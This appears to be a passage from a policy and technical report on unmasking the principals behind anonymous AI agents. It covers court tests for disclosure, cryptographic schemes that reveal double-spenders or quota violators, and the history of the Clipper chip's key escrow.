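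Each of a car's certificates contains a number called a linkage value. Two *linkage authorities* each calculate one half of it from a secret seed they keep for the car. The system combines the halves by writing a 1 wherever their binary digits differ, so 110 and 011 give 101. An authority that knows only its own half can't recognize the car's certificates, because the other half could turn it into any value. The body that signs the certificates sees the linkage values but doesn't know which car they are for, while a registration body knows the car but can't read the values.

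When cars report bad messages from another car, the investigating authority needs help from all of these bodies. The signing and registration bodies trace the certificate to the car's enrolment, and both linkage authorities release their current seeds for that car. Other cars can then calculate the linkage values in its remaining certificates and ignore its messages. Each seed is derived from the previous one by a one-way function, so releasing the current seeds doesn't expose the car's earlier trips. This reveals less than releasing a traceable signature's tracing number.

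The car system mainly excludes bad senders, some of which only have a broken sensor. It isn't designed to give a victim somebody to sue. An opener for AI agents has to reveal a legal name, which is worth far more to a corrupt official or a thief than a list of faulty cars.

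## Setting the legal conditions for unmasking

If the only rule is that sealed records will be opened "after abuse", a key holder can't tell what to do when a request arrives. A supplier might call a trading company's hard bargaining abuse, and a minister might say the same of a leaked document. He et al. distinguish how hard it is to identify someone, which depends on a system's architecture, from the grounds for doing so, which only a country's law can settle. The law has to state who may ask, for which harms, on what evidence and before whom. It also has to state whether an order covers one act or all of them, and whether the principal hears about it in time to object.

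Courts have worked on these questions for decades in cases about anonymous internet users. An internet provider can usually tell which customer was using an IP address (the number that identifies a connection) at a given minute. This puts the provider in much the same position as a key holder, so the cases are a fair guide to unmasking agents.

### How strong a case the victim needs

American copyright law sets the lowest bar for unmasking. Under section 512(h) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can ask a court clerk for a subpoena that orders an online service to identify an alleged infringer. The owner files a copy of its takedown notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement that it wants the name only to protect its copyright. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena, and no judge looks at the evidence unless somebody objects. Appeals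 courts have held since 2003 that these subpoenas don't reach providers that merely carry traffic.

The procedure is quick and cheap, which helps a copyright owner pursue thousands of infringers, but it is also easy to misuse. In 2022, Bayside Advisory sought the name behind a Twitter account that had posted photographs in tweets mocking a billionaire. Twitter objected, and a federal judge quashed the subpoena. A service less willing to pay lawyers would probably have handed over the name.

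Courts ask for much more when the anonymous act is criticism. In 2000, Dendrite International, which sold software to drug companies, sued four people over posts on a Yahoo message board. *Anonymous critics reclaim free speech protection*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that companies bringing such suits said false posts could make share prices plunge, while privacy groups suspected that many plaintiffs only wanted to identify and punish their critics, for example by firing them. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the trial court let Dendrite seek the names of two posters who were current or former employees but refused to let it identify a third, John Doe 3.

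A New Jersey appeals court upheld the refusal in 2001 and set out what is now called the Dendrite test. The plaintiff must try to notify the poster, quote the exact statements, and produce evidence for each element of its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the poster's right to speak anonymously. Dendrite lost because it hadn't shown that Doe 3's posts harmed it. The same court applied the same standards to a second case that day and ordered disclosure, according to the law firm Proskauer. The plaintiff in that case, Immunomedics, had evidence that the poster was an employee who had broken a confidentiality agreement.

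The Delaware Supreme Court case *John Doe No. 1 v. Patrick Cahill and Julia Cahill* (2005) concerned anonymous comments about Patrick Cahill, a town councilman. On a local newspaper's blog, "Proud Citizen" had called him paranoid and written of his "obvious mental deterioration." The trial judge ordered Comcast to name the poster because the Cahills were suing in good faith. He also thought the misspelling "Gahill" might be an accusation that the councilman had had a gay affair.

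The Supreme Court reversed the order, worried that a plaintiff with a weak case could get a critic's name, drop the suit and take revenge outside court. It therefore required plaintiffs to try to notify the poster and to present enough evidence to survive *summary judgment*, the stage at which a judge dismisses claims too weak to need a trial. The court dropped Dendrite's final weighing step, reasoning that the evidence test already did this weighing. It also excused public figures from proving what they can't know without the name, such as whether the poster knew the statement was false. The Cahills still lost because the court thought reasonable readers would take the remarks as opinion. The Maryland Court of Appeals later recommended the full Dendrite test to its own trial judges.

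Anonymous speakers get less protection when they break into a computer system to deliver their message. In *Warren Hospital v. John Does* (2013), the defendants had allegedly hacked a hospital's email system to send insults to its staff. The New Jersey Appellate Division, which had written the Dendrite test, declined to apply it strictly to them.

English courts start from the duty of whoever knows the wrongdoer's identity. They can compel disclosure with a *Norwich Pharmacal order*, named after a drug company that wanted customs officials to reveal who was importing a chemical it had patented. In that case, the House of Lords held that anyone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, must help the victim identify the wrongdoer, though the victim may have to pay the cost.

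A leading modern example is the UK Supreme Court's *The Rugby Football Union v Consolidated Information Services Limited* (2012). The rugby union sold tickets on condition that nobody resell them above face value. It then found tickets with a face value of £20 to £55 on Viagogo, where anonymous sellers were asking up to £1,300. To get an order disclosing the sellers' names, the union had to show an arguable wrong and persuade the court that disclosure was necessary and proportionate. The court listed ten factors, including the strength of the case, other ways to get the information, and harm to any innocent people the order might name. The union didn't have to promise to sue, because disciplining a club also counts as redress. Viagogo argued that the court should consider only how useful each seller's name was to the union. The court rejected this, counted the deterrent effect on future sellers,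 and upheld the order.

### When the police ask

In 2006, Swiss police monitoring a file-sharing network recorded an IP address used to exchange child sexual abuse images. They passed it to the Slovenian police, who asked the internet provider for the customer's name without getting a court order. The provider named Igor Benedik's father. A search of the family home led the police to Benedik, and a Slovenian court convicted him.

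In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that Benedik could expect his identity to stay private, rejecting the government's argument that he had given up his privacy by exposing his IP address to everyone on the network. A name and address, joined to a record of someone's activity online, can reveal beliefs and intimate habits. SCL's *Human Rights Judgment on Accessing IP Address Information* (2018) reports that the judges found by six votes to one that Slovenia had violated his right to private life. Slovenian law was unclear about whether police needed a court order, and no independent body supervised their requests. On this reasoning, a company whose agent shows a credential to twenty shops a day hasn't, by doing so, agreed to let the police learn who owns the agent.

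The EU's highest court was more permissive in a case about piracy. Copyright owners in France collect the IP addresses of suspected pirates and send them to a public agency, originally called Hadopi and now part of Arcom. The agency gets the subscribers' names from internet providers, warns each subscriber twice, and may refer a third offense to prosecutors. No judge is involved in the first two steps, and France's top administrative court doubted that judges could review so many requests.

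The Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) allowed an agency to identify suspected online pirates from their IP addresses, on several conditions. Providers must store names, IP addresses and other traffic data strictly separately, so that nobody can combine them into a profile. The agency may use a name only to identify a suspect, and an independent body must audit the system regularly. If the same person offends again after two warnings, a court or independent body must approve before officials link the name to the titles of the pirated works. A person must take part in that decision. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* explains that the judges feared "systemic impunity" if investigators couldn't use IP addresses, which may be the only lead in online copyright cases.

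France's system did not meet these conditions. In April 2026, the Conseil d'État, the country's top administrative court, found that the rules neither ensured separate storage nor required approval for the third link (*Protecting copyright from piracy*). *Graduated response mechanism designed to combat online piracy of protected works* (Blocman, 2026) reports that the government must repeal the offending provisions. In the meantime, the court let the agency keep sending first and second warnings.

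The campaigners who brought the case objected to the 2024 ruling despite its conditions. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls the ruling the end of online anonymity in practice and predicts that outside reviewers will just click a "validation" button. The prediction is plausible wherever one reviewer handles thousands of similar files, but key holders for agents would probably receive far fewer requests if the law required each applicant to produce evidence first.

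The EU court's approach offers a way to decide between opening one act and opening all of them. The first opening could reveal the name behind one disputed order. Linking that name to more of the agent's acts would then need new approval on stronger grounds, and releasing a tracing number would need those grounds from the start.

### One agent, two complaints

Suppose the trading company's agent fails to pay for its $8,000 order and, in the same week, posts on a public forum for small businesses, "That shop is run by crooks. Half its codes are stolen." The shop requests one opening over the unpaid order and another over the post. The table compares the Delaware test with the English one.

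| Act | Delaware (Cahill) | England (Norwich Pharmacal) |
|---|---|---|
| "Run by crooks" | Refuse, because readers will take it as opinion | Probably refuse, because the case is too weak to outweigh the poster's privacy |
| "Half its codes are stolen" | Open if the shop swears to facts showing that the codes are genuine | Open if the shop can point to serious financial loss |
| The unpaid order | Open, after trying to notify the buyer and allowing time to object | Open, possibly before the buyer knows anything |

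The evidence rules differ on the sentence about stolen codes. American law generally makes the shop prove that such a statement is false, while English law makes the poster prove that it is true. Since 2013, however, a business suing for defamation in England has had to show serious financial loss, whereas Delaware requires no proof of damage for a written libel. A shop with perfect supplier records and no lost customers would therefore get the name in Delaware but probably not in England. A shop that lost half its customers but can't trace where its codes came from might get the name in England but not in Delaware.

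Both tests would open the record of the unpaid order. The shop has the signed order, its delivery records and an unpaid invoice. It can't prove that the buyer never meant to pay, but the Delaware judges excused plaintiffs from proving a poster's state of mind, and the same reasoning applies here. They wrote their test for speech, though, and American courts often require less when an anonymous act involves little speech. In the fraud case, the important difference between the tests is notice, because the notice required by the Delaware procedure gives a thief time to empty a bank account.

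A rule for agents could base the evidence required for unmasking on the type of harm alleged. A politician trying to identify a critic should need stronger evidence than a shop trying to identify a customer who hasn't paid an invoice.

### Victims who can't unmask anyone themselves

Dendrite, the Cahills and the rugby union all went to court on their own behalf, whereas victims in the Chinese system have to go through officials.

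The argument against that restriction is that officials have other priorities and sometimes lack the power to help. In 1999, somebody placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy. The internet provider refused to identify the person, and the Finnish courts found that they had no authority to compel it. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect the boy. An escrow system could fail its users in the same way if it gives victims no practical way to obtain a name.

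The case for the restriction is that some people who present themselves as victims have other motives. A company called Golden Eye and 13 other claimants asked an English court for the names of internet customers whom they accused of sharing films illegally. The UK Supreme Court later noted that the accusation could involve downloading pornography, and that innocent customers might have paid just to avoid embarrassment. An opener that took requests directly from private parties would attract similar schemes, and software could write their demand letters in bulk.

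Letting victims apply to a court, while limiting what they receive, addresses most of both concerns. In the license fraud, the court could receive the name itself and forward the shop's claim to the trading company. If the company pays or defends itself through a lawyer, the shop may never need the name. If the company ignores the claim, the court gives the shop the name for use in that lawsuit only. The hundred shops that lost $80 each could apply together through a trade association and share the cost. They could also argue, as the rugby union did, that each name is worth more because disclosing it deters other thieves.

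### Notice and emergencies

"Proud Citizen" kept his anonymity in court because federal law required Comcast to tell him about the order. He objected in January 2005, lost in June and won on appeal in October. If Comcast had complied without telling him, an appeal would have come too late to protect his anonymity because the plaintiff would already have known his name. This is a strong reason to give notice before opening a sealed record and to wait for any appeal to be decided. Notice can also catch mistakes, such as a stolen credential or a record that names the wrong company.

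The Delaware court thought giving notice burdened a plaintiff very little, which is true when the evidence is already on a public blog. In a fraud, a warning lets the thief resell the codes and delete the agent's records. A court can deal with much of this by freezing the money and ordering the hosting firm to preserve its files before anyone contacts the principal. If secrecy is still necessary, the judge can delay notice until a fixed date and appoint somebody to argue the absent party's side. In the Golden Eye case, the English court heard from Consumer Focus, a consumer body, on behalf of customers who didn't yet know about the claim. Notice should also go through the issuer to a person at the company, because a message sent to the agent may never reach a human.

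People disagree about whether a judge should have to approve unmasking in an emergency. Suppose an agent is shutting down a hospital's computers at three in the morning. Supporters of a faster route say that people could die while waiting for a hearing. According to the Conseil d'État, European law normally requires approval before access but makes an exception for "duly justified emergencies." Opponents reply that courts can keep a judge on call, and that people who want to avoid judicial review will learn to call everything an emergency. Criminals have already exploited such shortcuts. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in the name of the police.

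The hospital first needs to stop the agent, and canceling its credential or blocking its connection may do that without revealing a name. An emergency opening makes sense only if knowing the name could prevent the harm, for example when only the principal can shut the agent down. The key holders should then call the requesting office back on a number they already have, and a judge should review the opening within a day or two.

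### Four countries and one sealed name

Suppose the shop is in France, the trading company is in Brazil, the agent runs on a server in Singapore and the key holders are in Ireland. France has a good claim to decide the dispute, since the loss occurred there. Brazil has an interest in protecting its company's privacy. Singapore is involved only because the hosting firm had spare machines there. But only an Irish court can readily force the key holders to act, so Irish law will probably determine whether the record is opened, even if another country's law governs the unpaid bill. Similarly, in Benedik's case, the Swiss police found the IP address, but a Slovenian company had the name, so the dispute was about Slovenian law.

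Traditionally, French prosecutors asked the Irish government for help and waited months. Since August 18, 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let them send an order directly to a service provider's office or legal representative in any member state except Denmark. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.

The regulation treats a name as less sensitive than other data. A prosecutor can demand one for any criminal offense without a judge's approval, and normally without notifying the authorities in the provider's country. A judge must approve orders for the content of messages and for most traffic data, and the offense must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. If there is an imminent threat to life, safety or critical infrastructure, police can demand a name without prior approval, provided their national law allows this in domestic cases.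 They must seek approval within 48 hours and delete the data if they don't get it. After *Benedik*, it is hard to see why a name should count as less sensitive when it is already attached to a record of someone's conduct.

The regulation may not help the French shop much. It covers criminal proceedings, so an ordinary unpaid bill doesn't qualify. It applies mainly to communications, domain-name and data-storage services, so a body that only holds a share of an opening key may fall outside it. It also doesn't require providers to decrypt data, so an issuer could comply by handing over a sealed block that the prosecutor can't read.

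When the key holders are in different countries, each holder's court applies its own legal test, and the number of holders who must cooperate determines which test a request has to meet. Suppose there are three holders, whose courts apply a lenient, a moderate and a strict test. If any one holder can open a record, every applicant will go to the court with the lenient test. If two must cooperate, a record is opened whenever the request meets the moderate test, and if all three must, the request has to meet the strict one.

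A designer can reduce the confusion by naming one court in the credential's terms, as the blockchain Concordium does by requiring a Swiss court order. But the designer can't use those terms to avoid the legal test for disclosure. When the rugby union argued that Viagogo's users had agreed to disclosure by accepting the site's privacy policy, the UK Supreme Court replied that they had agreed, at most, to proportionate disclosure.

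### How permitted purposes grow

The conditions for unmasking tend to loosen once a system is running, because the names have already been collected and each new use looks reasonable by itself. Singapore's government said in 2020 that its TraceTogether app would use its data only to trace Covid-19 contacts. In January 2021, the government acknowledged that the police could use the data in criminal investigations and had done so in a murder case.

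Courts can also widen the purposes for which identities may be disclosed. According to eucrim, the EU's Court of Justice required independent review in 2016 before authorities could use retained communications data. In 2020, it accepted the blanket storage of customers' names to fight crime in general, and in 2024 it let a copyright agency match names to IP addresses for a first warning without any review. The campaign group EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) connects the 2024 ruling to the debate over new EU legislation on storing such data. The grounds for opening an agent registry's records could likewise widen within a decade, from terrorism to unpaid parking fines.

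A closed list of offenses slows this down. After the TraceTogether revelation, Singapore's parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime. A list works best if it names offenses and minimum losses, such as payment fraud above $1,000 in total, since officials can stretch a phrase like "serious harm" to fit almost anything. Because agents may cause damage nobody has thought to list, legislators can add offenses later, but they should apply each new one only to records sealed afterward. The readable label on each sealed record can help, because it preserves the conditions the principal accepted at the time.

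Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, have a mixed record. Section 215 of the US Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records, was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept extending it until it lapsed in March 2020. Destroying old opening keys on a set date is a firmer limit, because no later law can bring them back. The destruction date has to come after the deadline for ordinary lawsuits, or nobody will be able to open the record for a shop that discovers a fraud late.

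## Letting a fixed rule decide who can be unmasked

Legal conditions for unmasking work only if judges and key holders apply them. For a few kinds of abuse, a designer can do without judges and key holders, because an agent that breaks the rule produces the evidence that reveals its principal. For some other kinds, cryptography can at least limit which signatures an opener can open.

### Cash that names a double-spender

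A digital coin is only data, so its owner can copy it and spend it at two shops. Shops could prevent this by checking every coin with the bank before accepting it, but Chaum, Fiat and Naor considered that rather expensive in *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (1990). In their system, shops accept coins without contacting the bank. Customers stay anonymous even to the bank unless they spend a coin twice, which reveals their account number.

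Later versions do this with a straight line. The line here is the one that split the opening key among three holders, except that 7 now stands for the principal's identity. Each coin has a serial number and a secret slope, in this case 3:

y = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

1. The first shop picks a random number, 2. The agent answers 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, which leaves 2, so the shop stores the point (2, 2) with the serial number. Like a single share of the opening key, one point reveals nothing about the 7.
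2. The agent spends the same coin at a second shop, which picks 5. The answer is 7 + 3 × 5 = 22, which leaves 0, so this shop stores (5, 0).
3. The bank receives the same serial number twice and computes the slope, −2/3. Dividing by 3 modulo 11 means multiplying by 4, so the slope is −8, which leaves 3. The identity is 2 − 3 × 2 = −4, which leaves 7.

The agent can't give a false answer, because it has to prove in zero knowledge that the answer fits values the bank signed. *Compact E-Cash* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya, 2006) extended the method to a wallet of perhaps a thousand coins that takes up about as much space as one coin did in earlier systems. The wallet holds two random seeds, from which the agent calculates every coin's serial number and slope. In the notation of Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2009), the answer for coin i is x + R·F_t(i), where x is the identity, R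 is the shop's random number and F_t(i) is the slope. Since each coin has its own slope, answers from two different coins don't reveal the identity.

Chaum and his coauthors found two ways to cheat their original system. In one, a customer could spend a coin honestly and then give the details to a dishonest second shop, which would submit the same challenge and answer as the first. The bank would know that one shop was lying but not which one, and it couldn't identify the customer from two identical answers. To prevent this, Chaum and his coauthors gave every shop its own fixed challenge.

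The bank could also frame a customer for double-spending. To prevent this, the customer signs a set of scrambled values when she withdraws a coin. The bank inspects half of them to check that she formed them correctly. To prove double-spending later, it must unscramble at least one more, which it can do only if she spent the coin twice.

Double-spending can also expose the customer's other coins. In one version of Compact E-Cash, the customer encrypts the seed for her serial numbers under her own key, and the bank stores the ciphertext. Spending a coin twice reveals the value that decrypts the seed, so the bank can find all her other payments. This has much the same effect as releasing a tracing number, but no authority can trace an honest customer this way. Camenisch and colleagues rejected the usual alternative, a trusted third party, because customers would never be anonymous to that party.

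### Credentials with a limited number of uses

A fixed rule can limit how many calls a user makes anonymously. In k-times anonymous authentication, a user can log in to a service anonymously up to k times and becomes identifiable after that. *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025) credits Teranishi and colleagues with first defining this scheme.

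An agent that runs for months would soon use up a fixed allowance. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) instead gives an agent n new tokens in each time period. The agent calculates each token's serial number from a secret seed, the period and a counter that runs from 0 to n − 1. If the limit is 30 orders a day, the agent has only 30 serial numbers for that day, and a thirty-first order has to repeat one. The repeat puts two points on the same line, which reveals the agent's principal. Properly working software stops at 30, so only a dishonest or malfunctioning agent exposes its principal.

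This scheme was also much faster than its predecessor. With one token per period, using the token took the agent 13 exponentiations, the main unit of work in this kind of cryptography. The earlier scheme needed at least 1,417 at the lowest security setting that Camenisch and colleagues thought reasonable.

Some newer designs put money at stake instead of a name. Vac's *rln v1*, a specification for limiting spam on anonymous networks, uses the same line, with the member's secret in place of the 7 and a hash of the message as x. Anyone who sees two different messages from one member in the same period can calculate the secret. *ZK API Usage Credits*, a 2026 proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would apply this to paid calls to AI models. Users pay a deposit, and those who overspend reveal the key that lets others take it. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that the deposit is a public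 transaction, and a currency exchange's records may connect it to a person. Observers would then know who uses private AI services, though not for what.

Traceable ring signatures apply a similar rule without an issuer. In *Traceable Ring Signature*, Fujisaki and Suzuki give each signature a tag containing the members' public keys and an issue, such as an auction number. Suppose twenty suppliers' agents may each submit one anonymous bid. If an agent submits the same bid twice, anyone can see that both came from the same agent, but not which one. If it submits two different bids, anyone can work out its public key.

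Someone who steals a signer's key can break this anonymity by signing something new under an old tag and checking whether the two signatures reveal the key's owner. Liu (2025) reports in *Traceability for Free* that traceable ring signatures are much less studied and deployed than linkable ones, which show only that the same member signed twice.

### A second authority for each message

An ordinary opener can identify the signer of any group signature. In 2012, Sakai and colleagues proposed limiting this power with *message-dependent opening*. A second authority, the *admitter*, must release a token for a particular message before the opener can identify anyone who signed it. In the license fraud, a court could act as admitter and release a token for the exact text of the disputed order. The opener could then identify the trading company but couldn't trace its other orders to it.

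The method uses identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key and the holder of a master secret can compute the matching decryption key. The agent encrypts its principal's identity using the order's text as the key, then encrypts the result again under the opener's public key. The opener can remove the outer layer but needs the admitter's token to remove the inner one.

Splitting an opening key also divides the power to open signatures, but the holders then have to cooperate on each one. With message-dependent opening, one token is enough for every signature on the same message. In *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model*, Libert and Joye give the example of metro passengers who prove they have paid by signing the date and time. After a crime, the police could identify everyone who used a line during a certain interval without a separate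 joint calculation for each passenger.

Most of those passengers would be innocent, so the wording of messages matters a great deal. A token exposes one buyer if every order includes a unique number, but it exposes a million agents if they all sign the phrase "I accept the terms." The admitter also has to name an exact message, so it can't issue a token for "all fraudulent orders."

The first version that Sakai and colleagues could prove secure without idealizing the hash function limited the opener's power only up to a preset number of tokens. Libert and Joye removed that cap, but their signatures are 68 kilobytes each in a group of a million members, about twice as large as before. An agent that signs 30 orders a day would produce about 2 megabytes of signatures daily, which is a manageable amount. However, an official called the admitter still decides which messages to admit, and the admitter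 and opener can open everything if they collude.

### A rule fixed when the agent signs

*Bifurcated Signatures* (Libert, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme in which a rule determines, at signing, whether the signature can ever be traced. The rule is a function P(M, id, w) of the message, the signer's identity and some private information, such as a hidden payment amount. An opening authority can trace the signature if the result is 0, but nobody can if it is 1. The signer encrypts (1 − P) × id under the authority's key and proves that it applied the rule correctly.

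Suppose the rule makes orders above $1,000 traceable. For the $8,000 order, P is 0, so the encrypted block contains the identity, 7. For an $80 order, P is 1, so the block contains 0, and even someone who seized all the authorities' keys would find no identity in it.

Shops can't tell the two kinds of signature apart, which keeps private amounts hidden. Signers can't make an untraceable signature when the rule requires a traceable one, even with the authorities' help. The principal knows in advance whether a signature will be traceable and can decide not to sign. Libert and colleagues have in mind people such as journalists who sign articles criticizing a dangerous government. A later government could change the rule for new signatures, but it couldn't make the old ones traceable.

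A future quantum computer couldn't break this anonymity, because it doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem. But it requires trusting whoever generates the system's public parameters. The security proof uses an alternative set that looks the same as the real one but lets its creator identify every signer. Libert and colleagues assume that a trusted party does the setup, and a designer would have to justify that assumption to the journalist. They describe their quantum-resistant version as only a first demonstration that the idea is feasible.

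### Which abuses a rule can recognize

| Abuse | What a fixed rule can do |
|---|---|
| Spending a coin twice | Reveal the principal |
| Exceeding a quota of calls | Reveal the principal |
| Submitting two different bids or votes | Reveal the principal |
| Fraud, such as the unpaid license order | Keep large orders traceable, but not tell which are fraudulent |
| Harassment | Limit the number of messages, but not judge what they mean |
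| Negligence | Nothing, because someone has to decide what a careful principal would have done |

The first three abuses are visible in the signatures themselves, but the license fraud is not, because the offense was the later failure to pay. Libert and colleagues object similarly to credentials that reveal a user only after k uses, since a user can sign one harmful message and disappear. A bifurcated signature could have kept the $8,000 order traceable, but a person would still have had to decide whether to trace it. A thief who took $80 from each of a hundred shops would stay below the $1,000 limit every time.

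A designer can turn that last fraud into a quota violation. Suppose the issuer allows each company five credit orders a day, and the shops compare serial numbers. The thief could steal $400 from five shops, but a sixth theft that day would reveal its name. The limit would also force an honest company to pay immediately for its sixth order, so it suits small businesses better than large ones.

### Honest agents that unmask themselves

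Automatic unmasking treats a company with a software fault the same as a thief. Suppose that on a busy morning the trading company starts two copies of its agent from the same saved state, so both have the same seed and a counter at 0. One copy uses the first token at a shop that picks 2, and the other uses it at a shop that picks 5. The shops compare records and calculate 7, although the company hasn't exceeded its quota. Choosing tokens at random wouldn't help much. If each copy used 30 of the same 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one overlap would be about 60%.

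A restored backup creates the same danger, because it brings back tokens that the agent has already spent. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that an outside action happens exactly once. They also had an agent make payments through a simulated bank and restored it to a point just before each payment. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

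The simulated bank could recognize a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agents generated new numbers. Ordinary software usually repeats a request exactly, whereas a language model tends to write a slightly different one, even on its least random setting, because of rounding differences in the chips.

This habit of rewriting makes accidental unmasking more likely. Under Vac's specification, an exact repeat has the same hash, so it produces the point (2, 2) again and reveals nothing new. A reworded request might hash to 5, which gives a second point and reveals the 7. Traceable ring signatures also identify a member who signs two different messages, while signing the same message twice only links the two signatures.

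In the system with refilling tokens, the shop chooses a new random number each time, so even an exact repeat is dangerous. Zheng and colleagues describe a malicious payee who crashes an agent after a payment so it will pay again. They didn't test credentials that reveal their owner, but a curious shop could presumably use the same trick to learn a customer's name.

The main protection is to keep the token counter where a restore can't rewind it, and to advance it before sending a token. In Camenisch and colleagues' published protocol, the agent advances the counter only at the end, so a crash just before then leaves a spent token looking unused. If the agent advances it first, a crash wastes a token, which is harmless. Parallel copies can share one counter service or use separate ranges, such as 0 to 14 and 15 to 29.

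If an agent's clock goes back a day, the agent may reuse yesterday's serial numbers. Camenisch and colleagues recommend checking that the clock hasn't gone backward since the last use, but a restored agent may have lost its record of that use.

Zheng and colleagues propose putting a log between the agent and outside services. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. It would return the old response if the request meant the same thing as an earlier one, and block the request if, for example, the recipient had changed. They haven't built this system and acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker. For credentials, a counter that can't go backward is simpler and probably safer.

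Camenisch and colleagues also designed "glitch protection" for accidental reuses that happen anyway. If the system allows three glitches a year, the first three reuses only link the repeated tokens to one another, but a fourth identifies the principal. Someone could cheat by using three glitches at the end of December and three more in January, so a second version counts glitches over a moving window. The work and storage for each token grow with the number of glitches allowed.

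Gürel, Şen and Yayla (2026) note in *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* that the standard version of this spam control ties identity, permission and penalty to a single secret key. This creates an additional problem for large companies, because if a company gives the same key to fifty agents, a fault in any one of them can cost the company its deposit.

### Refusing the second use instead

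Opponents of automatic unmasking argue that a service can refuse a repeated token instead. *STAR* (2026) describes a version of limited-use credentials in which the user calculates a value from a secret key, the time period and a counter, and proves that the counter is below the limit. The service rejects any value it has already recorded in that period. A draft posted at the IETF (2026) would let customers spend prepaid credits for API calls in a similar way and receive anonymous change. If an honest company's agent restarts and accidentally repeats a token, the company loses one request but stays anonymous.

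This argument is strong for double-spending and quotas. Chaum, Fiat and Naor needed to identify cheats because shops in their scheme accepted coins without contacting the bank. Most services that deal with AI agents are online anyway, and if a service refuses the second use, nothing is lost and there is no reason to sue anyone. But services that share a quota need a common record that updates immediately, or two copies of an agent could spend the same token at the same moment.

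Exclusion can also work when a person has to judge the abuse. With blacklistable anonymous credentials, which Patrick Tsang and colleagues proposed in 2007, a forum can add a harassing session to a public list. Each later visitor proves in zero knowledge that none of the listed sessions was theirs. The harasser can't produce that proof, so the forum keeps them out without learning who they are. The proofs take longer as the list grows, and a harasser who obtains a second credential can return.

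Exclusion still leaves the first shop unpaid, as it did in Chaum's 1985 plan. It would also leave the police with no one to arrest after an attack on a hospital.

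## How earlier escrow and identity schemes were broken, abused or refused

When a fixed rule can't recognize an abuse, somebody has to hold the power to reveal a name or unlock a message. Governments, companies and volunteers have held such powers since the early 1990s. A few of their systems had cryptographic flaws. More failed because an outsider took over the access, a court demanded more than the designers expected, or customers wouldn't buy the product.

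### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls, and the US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) how the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative that would let the police listen, and how AT&T recalled its original model.

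The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the Clipper chip as a voluntary product that would protect callers and preserve lawful wiretaps. The administration declined either to ban strong encryption or to promise every American an unbreakable product.

Each chip contained its own secret *unit key*. The government kept two halves of that key in separate places, and neither half was any use alone. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named the two escrow agents as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury. At the start of every call, the chip sent a *law enforcement access field*, a block containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the *session key*, the key for that call. To listen in,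 the police would do the following:

1. Record the call and the block, and use a key common to all Clipper chips to read the serial number.
2. Send the serial number to both escrow agents, certify that they had a lawful wiretap, and receive the two halves of the unit key.
3. Combine the halves in the same way as the car system combines its two linkage values.
4. Use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

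The Justice Department promised that the police's decryption device would stop working for that chip when the wiretap order expired. But the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the unit key stayed the same for the life of the chip and unlocked every call to or from that telephone. The time limit therefore depended on the police's equipment, much as ending the use of a released tracing number depends on the shops.

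### Blaze's discovery

A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid access block from the other telephone. But it did not have the other chip's unit key, so it could not check whether the police could recover anything from the block. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, calculated partly from the session key, which both chips had.

The NSA gave Blaze a sample of Tessera, a computer card with the same escrow feature, and let him publish what he found. The card rejected a block if he changed a single bit or reused a block from an earlier session. But the checksum was only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. Someone evading escrow could feed random blocks to a chip until it accepted one, then send that block with the message. The recipient's unmodified device would work normally and the encryption would be just as strong, but the police would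 recover nonsense. In his 1994 paper, Blaze estimated that the search took about 42 minutes on average, which is too slow for a telephone call but tolerable for an email or a stored file.

NIST (1994) replied that the designers had known users could defeat the feature with enough effort, and that the system still met its main goal. The reply is a fair defense against the charge of incompetence but a weaker defense of the policy, because the criminals the police most wanted to listen to were the most likely to make that effort.

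Identity escrow has a remedy that Clipper lacked, a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted block contains a genuine identity. The shop in the license fraud checks this proof, so a block of nonsense fails. The challenge in a BBS signature has about 170 bits, and guessing it would take about 2^154 times as many attempts as guessing Clipper's checksum. The shop also has a reason to run the check, while two criminals talking by telephone had no reason to run Clipper's.

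### Why buyers and foreign governments refused

AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the Clipper system, and the government secured its cooperation by agreeing to buy a large number of the devices. By early 1996, AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of its telephone devices in four models, according to the National Research Council, and the model with only a Clipper chip had gone mainly to government customers. Blaze gives several reasons for the poor reception: Clipper required special hardware when encryption software was becoming almost free, the NSA kept the cipher secret, and nobody could explain why a criminal would choose a telephone that the government had said it could tap.

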